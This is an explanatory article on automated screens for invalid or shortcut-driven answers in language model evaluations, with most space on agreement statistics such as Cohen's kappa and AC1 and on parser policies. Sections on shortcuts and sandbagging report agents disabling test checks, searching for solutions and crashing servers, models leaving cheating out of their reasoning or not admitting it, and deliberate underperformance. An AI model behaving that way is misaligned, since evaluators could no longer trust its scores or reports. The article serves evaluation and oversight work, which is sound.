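# Agreement between automated screens for invalid or shortcut-driven answers in language model evaluations

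## What makes an answer invalid, and what can a screen see?

In an evaluation, developers, governments or independent testers measure what a language model can do by giving it a set of tasks and scoring its outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that many testers share. One evaluation can produce thousands of outputs, so software usually scores them, and it treats each one as an honest attempt at the task. But in some outputs the model may have refused, ignored the question, copied the answer, or scored low because someone told it to.

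Evaluators look for such cases with screens. A screen is an automatic rule, statistical test or model that marks answers, runs or whole models as suspect, and each mark is called a flag. Several screens exist for most kinds of bad answer. An evaluator who runs only one relies on it to flag roughly what the others would, and one way to check this is to run several on the same answers.

### From question to score

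An automated evaluation begins with an item, a single question or problem. The evaluation software puts the item into a prompt with instructions on how to answer, and sends the prompt to the model. A parser extracts the answer from the model's output, a grader compares the answer with a key, and the software averages the results into a score.

MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, lettered A to J. The prompt asks for a letter. If the model writes two paragraphs and ends by choosing C, the parser extracts the C, and the grader records a 1 if the key is also C and a 0 otherwise. If there is no fixed key, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to classify another model's output) can grade the answer against a written rubric. In an agent evaluation, the model works in a loop with tools, for instance by typing commands into an isolated computer. The grader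 then scores the whole run, often by testing the model's program or checking whether the model found a hidden string.

People read the final score as the share of such tasks that the model can do. That is correct only if the 1s come from ability and the 0s from the lack of it, and this can fail at every step. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a software bug or a wrong chat template may degrade the model a provider serves, in ways that are hard to detect from the average score. Grading can also introduce errors. For *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli reviewed 20 models' answers to 72 free-text questions, which software had graded by matching strings of characters. The software had rejected "(1+√5)/2" where the key said "golden ratio",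 and had accepted 2.7141 for 2.7183. Of the 168 answers it scored as errors, 83 were correct.

A better grader can correct this sort of grading fault, because the model did the task and the software misread the result. Regrading doesn't help with an invalid answer, since the output doesn't measure the ability in question.

### Four ways for an answer to be invalid

The simplest kind of invalid answer is a non-answer, which can be a refusal, an empty or garbled output, or text from which no answer can be read. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own agent tests and found refusals among the quality problems. A non-answer distorts results most when the software records it as something else. On Cacioli's 72 free-text questions, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 times, but the software logged each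 refusal as a confident answer and the grader scored it as an error. Because of this logging, the first version of the paper wrongly described the model as more confident when wrong than when right.

A model can also give a well-formed answer without using the question. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, tested two small Meta models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions under several sets of instructions. One set told the model to work out the most likely correct answer and then choose a different one. Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9% of the questions, the same letter it chose when the prompt contained formatting instructions and no question. Its accuracy was 9.9%, about what blind guessing among ten options would give. Under honest instructions it had got 38.4% right, so a reader who saw only the lower score might wrongly conclude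 that the model knew almost nothing about the subjects.

Shortcuts are ways to produce an answer or a passing score without doing the task that the evaluation is meant to measure. A model may pick option C because the prompt contains a leaked hint, such as a stray note that a professor favours C. A model that met the question and its answer key in training may return the memorised letter. Agent evaluations allow more kinds of shortcut. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Maia Hamin and Edelman, describes examples that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its own logs. Some models searched the internet for walkthroughs of security puzzles. Others disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass, or crashed a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

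Evaluators define cheating differently. Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task works in practice, and solves it in a way that undermines the measurement. AISI, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut. A model that breaks the rules by searching the web for the solution, finds nothing, and then solves the puzzle properly has cheated by AISI's definition but arguably not by Hamin and Edelman's. The published rates reflect this difference. Hamin and Edelman count only successful solutions that were due to cheating, and report between 0.1% and 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. AISI counts attempts, and its figure for GPT-5.4 is 14.1%, according to The Decoder's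 *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models and tasks also differ, so comparing these rates reveals little about which evaluator has the bigger problem.

Finally, a model may sandbag, scoring below its ability on purpose or on instruction. When Cacioli instructed Llama-3-8B to underperform, its accuracy on the same 2,000 questions fell from 38.4% to 21.7%. Most evidence for sandbagging comes from instructed cases like this one. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises an AISI report from around the turn of the year. According to that summary, AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but it had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

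These categories overlap because sandbagging describes why a score is low, while the others describe how the model produced its output. A model told to fail can refuse, pick the same letter every time, or work out the right answer and avoid it. Successful shortcuts bias the score upward, while refusals and sandbagging bias it downward.

### What screens read

Screens differ first in their raw material, and this limits which faults they can pick up at all.

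| What the screen reads | Example | What it usually judges |
|---|---|---|
| One output | A search for refusal phrases | One answer |
| The pattern over many answers | A measure of how evenly answers spread over the option letters | A test condition (one model under one set of instructions) |
| Stated confidence | A comparison of confidence on right and wrong answers | A whole model |
| Written reasoning | An LLM judge that looks for mention of a hint | One answer or one run |
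| An agent's actions and files | An LLM judge that reads the command log, or a check for altered test files | One run, or one action within it |

Screens that check one output at a time are easy to run and work well for non-answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests matching keywords for refusal phrases as a supplement to reading transcripts by hand. But a letter such as I can look like a valid answer to a multiple-choice question even when the model ignored the question. In Cacioli's experiment, the parser failed on at most 3 of the 2,000 outputs in any condition, so a screen for unreadable answers would have passed nearly all of the replies in which Llama-3-8B ignored the question. This problem is visible only across many answers, for example through response-position entropy, which falls as the answers concentrate on a few letters. A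 screen of this kind can miss isolated invalid answers, because a handful of copied answers among 2,000 would barely change its result.

A screen can also use a model's stated confidence as evidence. In the screen that Cacioli proposes, the evaluator asks the model after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The screen then computes the share of wrong answers that the model kept and the share of right answers that it withdrew. It flags a model that keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdraws at least half of its right ones, if the sample is large enough to support the verdict. Such a model's confidence is of little use for sorting right answers from wrong ones.

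AISI's results suggest that a model's written reasoning, also known as its chain of thought, is an unreliable place to look for shortcuts. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that AISI classed as cheating, because the model itself sets how much to write at each step. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

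The remaining evidence is the record of what the agent did. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it gave them to LLM reviewers. The reviewers' prompt contained a rubric with each benchmark's known cheating risks, examples of what to include and exclude under each heading, and an "other" category for anything new. Such a screen can catch a web search or a disabled check regardless of what the model wrote about it. It has little evidence when the shortcut involves no action, such as recalling a memorised answer.

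### What screens judge

A flag on a model means something different from a flag on an answer, so the right-hand column of the table matters as much as the left. For example, Cacioli scored DeepSeek-R1 on 452 two-option questions, separately from the free-text ones. R1 made only 6 errors but withdrew 95% of its correct answers, and the screen labeled it "Invalid". That label applies to R1's confidence signal, so discarding all of its answers because of the label would throw out 446 correct ones.

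If half the answers in a test condition fall on one letter, a pattern screen can flag the condition without showing which of those answers ignored the question. Some of them will be correct answers that happen to carry that letter. Tests for memorisation often judge the question rather than each answer, for instance by checking whether the model can reproduce the question's wording. A positive result casts doubt on every answer the model gives to that question, including any it worked out from scratch.

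A screen's error rate changes even between neighbouring levels, such as single actions and whole runs. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions, and an evaluator treats a run as suspect if it contains any flagged action. If the mistakes are independent, an innocent run of 100 actions goes unflagged with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such runs are wrongly flagged. The screen is therefore nearly useless for judging runs of this length, although it is very accurate on single actions. AISI's monitor labels both runs and actions, which lets a reader see which unit a figure refers to. If two screens judge different units, an evaluator needs a rule like this one to convert their flags to a common unit before comparing them, and the choice of rule will affect how well the screens appear to agree.

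### Counting a screen's mistakes

Once the unit is settled, four numbers describe how well a screen performs. In an invented example, a screen examines 1,000 answers, of which 50 are truly invalid.

| | Truly invalid | Valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of invalid cases that the screen flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of valid cases that it leaves unflagged, here 912 of 950, or 96%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are invalid, here 40 of 78, or 51%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are invalid, here 5%.

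Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b,

precision = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)).

Hamin and Edelman report rates of successful cheating from 0.1% to 4.8%, which they present as lower bounds. The screen in the table would have a precision of about 50% at the highest rate but 2% at the lowest, where 49 of every 50 flags would fall on honest runs.

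All of this requires someone to know which cases are truly invalid. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking LLM-based screens against human labels on a representative sample. AISI estimated how often its monitor misses cheating by running it on examples that people had already identified. Cheating that people have found by hand is probably easier to spot than cheating they have missed. If so, the monitor misses more than AISI's estimate suggests. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Where nobody has labelled the cases, an evaluator can still measure how closely two screens' flags agree, though high agreement does not establish that either screen is right. One such measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

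### Precedents in human testing

Psychologists have dealt with invalid answers for decades. Two widely used personality questionnaires, the MMPI-3 and the PAI, contain validity scales, which the clinician checks before interpreting the rest of the profile. As Cacioli explains, a person who answers "true" to every item, or who denies every problem, produces clinical scores that reflect a habit of responding rather than the content of the items. If the validity scales exceed their thresholds, the clinician does not interpret the clinical scores. There are several validity scales because answers can be invalid in several ways. Some scales detect over-reporting or under-reporting of problems, others detect random or contradictory answers, and a profile can be high on one and normal on another. Cacioli borrows this two-stage procedure for language models but does not claim that models have personalities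 or manage impressions.

Survey researchers have a related problem in careless responding, where people answer a questionnaire without paying attention. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 indices that detect it from answers or timing. The indices measure speed, unvarying answers (such as the longest run of identical responses) or inconsistency (such as different answers to items with similar content). Correlations between indices tend to be low unless they measure much the same thing. For example, someone who ticks "agree" all the way down produces a very long run but few contradictions between similar items, while someone who ticks at random produces short runs and many contradictions. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) reports that estimates of how many people respond carelessly range from 3% to 46%,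 depending on the sample and the detection criteria. In the paper's own survey of 1,112 Turkish students, 126 failed an item that told them which option to choose, and two indices computed from the answers were consistent with this. Across the wider literature, though, the paper notes that different methods flag overlapping but not identical sets of people, which is why survey researchers generally recommend using more than one.

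## How is agreement between two screens measured?

When two screens judge the same answers, each answer gets one of four possible pairs of verdicts. The common agreement statistics all combine the counts of these four pairs, here called a, b, c and d, with N as their total.

| | Second screen flags | Second screen does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| First screen flags | a | b |
| First screen does not flag | c | d |

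The layout is the same as for counting one screen's mistakes, except that a second screen's verdict stands where the truth was.

Two invented pairs of screens, each judging 1,000 answers, show how much the choice of statistic matters. Screens P and Q each flag 50 answers, including 20 that both flag. Screen R flags 200 answers, and screen S flags 20, all of which R also flags.

| | Both flag (a) | Only the first flags (b) | Only the second flags (c) | Neither flags (d) |
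|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 20 | 30 | 30 | 920 |
| R and S | 20 | 180 | 0 | 800 |

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, (a + d) / N, is the share of answers on which the two screens give the same verdict. It is 94% for P and Q and 82% for R and S.

Nearly all of the 94% agreement comes from the 920 answers that neither screen flagged. A screen that never flags anything would agree with P on 95% of the answers, more than Q does. *Reliability and measurement error*, a UCSF textbook chapter, gives a medical example of the same problem. Two radiologists each call five of 200 X-rays abnormal, and they agree on 95% of the X-rays even though none of the five are the same.

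Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two screens would reach by chance, if each kept its flag rate but placed its flags without regard to the other. With flag rates p1 and p2, the expected agreement is

p_e = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2),

and with observed agreement p_o,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

P and Q each flag 5% of the answers. By chance they would both flag 0.25% and both pass 90.25%, so the expected agreement is 90.5%. The observed agreement is 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. Their agreement is therefore about 37% of the way from chance to perfect. For R and S the expected agreement is 78.8% and the observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or about 0.15.

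Papers often describe kappa values in words. The Landis and Koch scale, reproduced in the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, labels agreement up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". On this scale, agreement is fair between P and Q and slight between R and S. The York text calls the scale only a guide, and R and S show one reason for caution, because 0.15 is the highest kappa these two screens could reach.

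### Different answers or different strictness?

R flags 180 more answers than S, so the two must disagree on at least 180 answers wherever the flags fall. In general, raw agreement cannot exceed 1 − |p1 − p2|. Putting this ceiling into the formula in place of p_o gives the maximum kappa:

maximum kappa = (1 − |p1 − p2| − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

For R and S the ceiling is 82%, which equals their observed agreement, so their kappa is at its maximum. P and Q have equal flag rates, so their kappa could have reached 1. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend considering kappa alongside its maximum and raw agreement, because kappa is so sensitive to how often each rater uses each category.

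The two pairs therefore disagree in different ways. P and Q are equally strict but disagree over which answers are bad. An evaluator who replaced P with Q would still discard 50 answers, but 30 of them would be different. R and S differ only in strictness, since S never flags an answer that R passes. Moving a cut-off could bring R and S closer together, but just making P or Q stricter would not resolve their disagreement, because they already flag equally often.

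If R produces a score and not just a verdict, the evaluator can test this reading of R and S further by tightening R's cut-off until it flags 20 answers, then checking whether they are the same 20 that S flags. If they aren't, R and S also rank the answers differently, which the original table could not show. A kappa at its maximum also means little when the stricter screen flags almost nothing. If S had flagged a single answer at random, there would have been a one-in-five chance that the answer was among R's 200.

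McNemar's test checks whether two screens differ in strictness. It uses only the answers on which they disagree:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If the screens are equally strict, b and c should be about the same, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 0 for P and Q and 180 for R and S. The test doesn't measure how well the screens agree, since P and Q would also score 0 if they had no flags in common. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found lopsided disagreement like that of R and S between two classifiers that decide whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint. For one type of hint, 883 disagreements went one way and 2 the other, and kappa was 0.06.

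Positive agreement leaves out the answers that neither screen flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the sum of both screens' flags:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c).

Positive agreement is 40 / 100, or 40%, for P and Q, and 40 / 220, or 18%, for R and S. This is often the most useful single number for an evaluator who plans to discard flagged answers, because it measures agreement on those answers. It does not correct for chance, but the chance level is easy to work out. Two unrelated screens with the same flag rate have a positive agreement about equal to that rate, so the 40% for P and Q should be compared with 5%.

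The odds ratio measures how strongly one screen's flag predicts the other's:

odds ratio = (a × d) / (b × c).

The odds that Q flags an answer are 20 to 30 among the answers P flags and 30 to 920 among the rest. The ratio of these odds, called the odds ratio, is about 20, where 1 would mean no association. For R and S, c is 0, so the odds ratio is infinite. Statisticians often add 0.5 to each count in such a case, which gives about 182. The odds ratio is good at detecting that two screens respond to something in common, even if their flag rates differ. However, it can be very large even when one screen misses 90% of what the other flags, as S does, so it cannot show whether one screen could replace the other.

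| Statistic | Question it answers | P and Q | R and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do the verdicts match? | 94% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far above chance is that? | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Maximum kappa | How high could kappa go at these flag rates? | 1 | 0.15 |
| Positive agreement | How much do the flags overlap? | 40% | 18% |
| Odds ratio | How strongly does one flag predict the other? | 20 | infinite |
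| McNemar's statistic | Does one screen flag more often? | 0 | 180 |

Real pairs usually mix the two kinds of disagreement. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (Sadi, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based scorer with three language models that rated 15,000 app interfaces from 1 to 5. The models consistently rated usability lower than the rules did, by more than a point in most conditions. Across all the ratings, removing each model's constant offset raised the average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, from 0.033 to 0.072. Agreement was still very low, so most of the disagreement was over which interfaces were good.

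### Why kappa falls when flags are rare

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. The better-known one is that two raters can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares two tables of 100 cases, each with 85% raw agreement. In the first, both raters say yes about half the time, and kappa is 0.70. In the second, one rater says yes 85 times and the other 90 times, and kappa is 0.32. "No" is the rare answer in the second table, but a rare flag has the same effect, since kappa doesn't depend on which category is rare.

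When flags are rare, two screens agree on most answers by chance, so the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement is small. For P and Q, the gap is only 9.5 percentage points, and each disagreement takes up a large part of it.

It is less clear whether this is a defect. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) analyses raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity and who make mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, kappa depends on the base rate but raw agreement does not. For example, suppose two screens each have 95% sensitivity and specificity and judge 1,000 answers. The average results are as follows.

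| Truly invalid answers | Flags per screen | Shared flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 452.5 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 50 | 95 | 47.5 | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 10 | 59 | 11.5 | 90.5% | 0.14 | 19% |

The screens are equally accurate in each row, which is why Gwet regards kappa's fall as a fault. But with ten invalid answers, each screen raises about 50 false alarms, mostly on different valid answers, so someone who swapped one screen for the other would discard a largely different set. Kappa and positive agreement both reflect this, while raw agreement doesn't. If a, b and c stay fixed while the number of answers that neither screen flags grows, kappa approaches positive agreement. So when flags are rare, a low kappa is a fair description of how little they overlap but a poor one of how accurate either screen is. An evaluator should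 not compare kappas from datasets with very different base rates as if they measured the screens alone.

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that, with raw agreement held fixed, kappa can be higher for raters who differ more in how often they say yes. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, two raters who say yes to 60 and 70 of 100 cases and agree on 60 have a kappa of 0.13. Two who say yes to 60 and 30, and also agree on 60, have a kappa of 0.26. The second pair would agree less often by chance, because one rater mostly says yes and the other mostly says no, so the same 60% agreement exceeds chance by more. An evaluator therefore can't tell from kappa alone whether two screens are equally strict.

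Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. Negative agreement is 2d / (2d + b + c), which is 97% for P and Q. The screens' positive agreement is only 40%, so they agree much more on which answers are good than on which are bad.

### Gwet's AC1 and the objection to it

Gwet proposed a new coefficient, AC1, that stays high in such cases. It has the same form as kappa, with a different figure for chance agreement. In Gwet's model, a rater judges some cases with certainty and the others by flipping a coin. Chance agreement arises only when at least one rater flips a coin, and the two then agree half the time. The share of cases with coin flips is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from the average flag rate p as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when raters flag half the cases and falls towards 0 as flags become rare. Half of this is the chance agreement:

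AC1 = (p_o − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

For P and Q, 2p(1 − p) is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.93. For R and S, AC1 is 0.78. Shankar and Bangdiwala found that unequal use of the two categories affects AC1 less than it affects kappa, although they preferred a third coefficient.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with flag rate p will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As flags become rarer, expected disagreement shrinks, so the same raw agreement produces a higher AC1 when it should produce a lower one. AC1 can come close to 1 even for raters whose verdicts are unrelated. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow. Their AC1 is 0.76 and their kappa is −0.11.

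This objection is decisive for screens. P and Q each flag 50 answers and share 20 of those flags, which gives an AC1 of 0.93. If they had placed their flags at random, they would share 2.5 on average, and AC1 would be about 0.90. If they shared none, it would be 0.89. These values are so close that an evaluator could hardly tell the three cases apart.

Gwet's own example has the same feature. Two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94% of them, but a chance-corrected coefficient closely related to kappa is slightly negative, which Gwet finds counterintuitive. One rater puts two people in the rare category, and the other puts five different people there. The raters may be doing well if the aim is to classify most people correctly, but if they were screens and the rare category meant "invalid", they would not have agreed on any flags.

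AC1's coin-flipping model also fits screens poorly, because a keyword search involves no random guessing. Kappa's assumption that the two screens flag answers independently is no more realistic, but it serves only as a point of comparison. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a separate use, but they insist that the Landis and Koch labels, which were made for kappa, should not be applied to AC1, because AC1 is usually larger than kappa.

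### An audit of 21 LLM judges

Published validations of LLM judges often report raw agreement alone. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with reference labels on three benchmarks. On one of these, MT-Bench, people had compared two responses in each of 2,391 cases and marked one as better or called a tie. The judges' raw agreement with these labels was between 79% and 85%, and their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. With both measures on a scale of 100, each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third on MT-Bench.

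This explanation accounts for only part of the gap. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

raw agreement − kappa = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e).

With 85% raw agreement and a chance rate of one third, kappa should be 0.775, which is 7.5 points below raw agreement. The paper's kappa is 0.48, which is 37 points below. A likely reason is that its raw agreement leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. At that chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65% over all comparisons. Leaving out the ties would then account for about 20 of the 37 points, and the correction for chance would account for the other 17.

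On RewardBench, where each item has only two possible verdicts, the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was about 10 points, and chance agreement explains nearly all of it. The best judge there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 95.6% raw agreement. If chance agreement were exactly one half, its kappa would be 0.91, and its actual kappa was 0.90.

The audit's advice to report kappa next to raw agreement is still sound, and it matters even more when screens rarely flag answers. For P and Q, the gap between the two statistics is 57 points, larger than any in the audit, and all of it comes from the correction for chance. But the MT-Bench figures also show that two statistics are comparable only if they cover the same cases. A comparison of screens can fail to meet this condition, for instance if raw agreement leaves out the answers that one screen could not process and kappa counts them as unflagged.

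### Three cautions about agreement figures

Small samples make these figures very uncertain. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for P and Q's kappa runs from about 0.24 to 0.49. With 100 answers in the same proportions, where each screen flagged five and two of those flags were shared, it would run from about −0.03 to 0.77. The number of flags matters as much as the number of answers, so a test with thousands of answers can still give an imprecise estimate if the screens flag only a few of them.

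Screens that judge whole models provide even fewer data points for measuring agreement. Young ranked 12 models by two classifiers and found a rank correlation of 0.67. With so few models, the standard 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.90, so the rankings could be nearly unrelated or nearly identical. Kappa can also be undefined. In the medical review *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, some pairs of reviewers sorted batches of only two to ten articles. Two pairs excluded every article in their batch, which made expected agreement 100%, so calculating kappa meant dividing by zero. The same would happen with two screens that flag nothing.

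Two screens can also agree by construction. If one flags a test condition when accuracy is below 20% and another flags it when the error rate is above 80%, they will always agree, because they use the same information. Usually the overlap is less obvious. In Sadi and colleagues' data, the rule-based score for visual complexity had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of interface elements, which was one of the score's inputs. They also asked each language model for three ratings in a single response, and in one condition the correlation between two of the ratings reached 0.97. When a model writes its ratings in sequence, the earlier ones are part of its input for the later ones. If an evaluator asks one LLM judge in a single prompt whether an answer is a refusal and whether it ignores the question, the two verdicts may agree for the same reason. Asking in separate calls removes this link,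 though both verdicts still come from the same model.

Finally, two screens can agree because they make the same mistakes, so agreement does not establish accuracy. A single judge can likewise be consistent but inaccurate. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the judge Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (reliability 0.98) on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers. Yet it changed its verdict on 37% of the comparisons when the two responses swapped places, and its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.29.

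Disagreements between two screens set a minimum on the number of mistakes they make, even when the correct verdicts are unknown. When the screens give opposite verdicts on an answer, exactly one is wrong. P and Q disagree on 60 answers, so they make at least 60 mistakes between them, and at least one of them makes 30 or more. The 940 answers on which they agree set no such minimum, because the screens could both be right or both be wrong on any of them.

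## Do screens agree on whether the model answered at all?

Empty outputs are easy to detect, but other non-answers are harder. A model can refuse without apologising, repeat one phrase until it reaches its length limit, or state its answer in a form that the parser doesn't recognise. Evaluators use four kinds of tool to find such outputs, and each makes different mistakes.

### Tools for finding non-answers

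Screens that match string patterns take the least computation. A refusal screen searches the output for phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so it misses refusals that are worded differently. It can also flag ordinary answers. *sudoLLM* (2025) cites a reply to a medical question that starts with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and goes on to give advice. Similar rules look for garbled text by measuring length, repetition and the density of symbols. Software can look for replies in the wrong language by checking the script or running a language identifier. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, compared such a rule with human reviewers on 972 replies. The rule and the reviewers agreed on 85.6% of them (kappa 0.69), but the rule rarely detected replies that mixed languages.

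A parser also acts as a screen, because the pipeline treats any output the parser can't read as a non-answer. Most parsers try strict patterns first and then looser ones. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard code for MMLU-Pro looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If the stricter patterns fail, it takes the last standalone letter from A to J. Under that rule, the refusal "I cannot help with that" is recorded as option I.

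An evaluator can avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token, the next unit of text. This always produces an answer, so it cannot show that the model would have refused. The most probable letter may also differ from the one the model goes on to write, as researchers had documented by 2024. Yeom and colleagues found another problem with translated labels. When French words replaced "True" and "False", a first-token probability would have covered only one letter of the word in nine of the ten models they checked.

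LLM judges can recognise indirect refusals and unusual formats, but some heavily favour one verdict. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) had several models grade Qwen3-32B's answers to the same trivia questions. Qwen3-32B itself accepted 3.1% of them, while R1-Llama-8B accepted 93.9%. A human check of 100 outputs found that Qwen3-32B rejected correct answers and R1-Llama-8B was biased towards acceptance. Judges also produce malformed output. Yeom and colleagues counted the answer as incorrect whenever this happened, and human reviewers agreed in 32 of 41 cases.

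Some pipelines combine these tools. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a small language model and a set of patterns both look for the chosen letter, and the pipeline uses the patterns' result only if the model returns no letter.

### Excluding or penalising non-answers

After a screen flags an output, the evaluator must decide how to score it. Suppose a strict parser extracts answers from 900 of a model's 1,000 outputs, and 720 of those answers are correct. A looser parser extracts the same 900 answers plus 60 more, of which 50 are correct.

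| | Answers read | Correct | Score if the rest count as wrong | Score without the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parser | 900 | 720 | 72% | 80% |
| Looser parser | 960 | 770 | 77% | 80.2% |

Like screens R and S, the two parsers differ only in strictness, and their kappa of 0.55 is the highest possible given their flag rates. Yet switching parsers raises the score by five points if the evaluator counts non-answers as wrong, and by almost nothing if the evaluator excludes them.

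Dropping unread outputs works well here because the model did about as well on the recovered questions (83%) as on the others (80%). It would overstate the model's ability if the unread outputs were mostly refusals of hard questions. An extreme case comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's scoring code drops unread outputs, so it reports 100%, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

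The effect is usually much smaller. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, excludes unreadable replies, and counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested models on sorting 38,377 documents into categories. The parser failed on 9 documents for gpt-oss-20b and 2,771 for Mistral 7B. Excluding the failures raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on each of three prompts but did not change how the prompts ranked.

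There is a reasonable argument for each policy. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts every non-answer as wrong because a licensing exam tests correct answers and because this keeps the number of questions the same for every model. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* also penalises non-answers by default, but notes that this mixes the ability to classify documents with the ability to follow formatting instructions. Penalising non-answers can also penalise good behaviour. When *JMed48k* removed the images from questions that needed them, GPT-5 models sometimes replied that the figure was missing, and the benchmark scored this as an error.

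The reason a model gave no answer should influence the choice. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) initially treats 8.2% of responses as missing data, mostly because of empty outputs and technical failures. A failed connection is not evidence of what the model knows, whereas a refusal does leave the user without an answer. Sometimes the evaluator's settings cause the problem. In Yeom and colleagues' study, a 256-token limit originally cut off two thirds of Qwen3-8B's replies in the middle of its reasoning, so the researchers turned off its reasoning mode and generated the replies again.

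The worst option is to replace a non-answer with a substantive verdict, as happened with DeepSeek-R1's refusals. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether transactions in synthetic bank records were part of money laundering, and its scorer recorded a missing verdict as "benign". Two thirds of the selected transactions were benign, so a model that returned nothing would have been marked correct on two thirds of them. In one run, Qwen3.5-27B returned no response in 38.7% of cases, mostly because of a limit on the combined length of input and output. The paper reports these cases separately in its error analysis.

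### Different parsers on the same outputs

Real parsers can disagree far more than the two in the example. Jo and colleagues applied several extraction rules to the outputs of five reasoning models and counted an answer as wrong if the rule failed to extract it. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with a rule that matches phrases such as "The answer is" and 72.1% with the testing software's built-in rule. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B with the phrase-matching rule but 7.5 points lower with the built-in one. Some of the weaker rules were designed for a simpler benchmark, so a careful evaluator would probably see a narrower range. But looser rules also introduce errors. In one output, a rule that takes the last stand-alone capital letter extracted the C from a unit of measurement.

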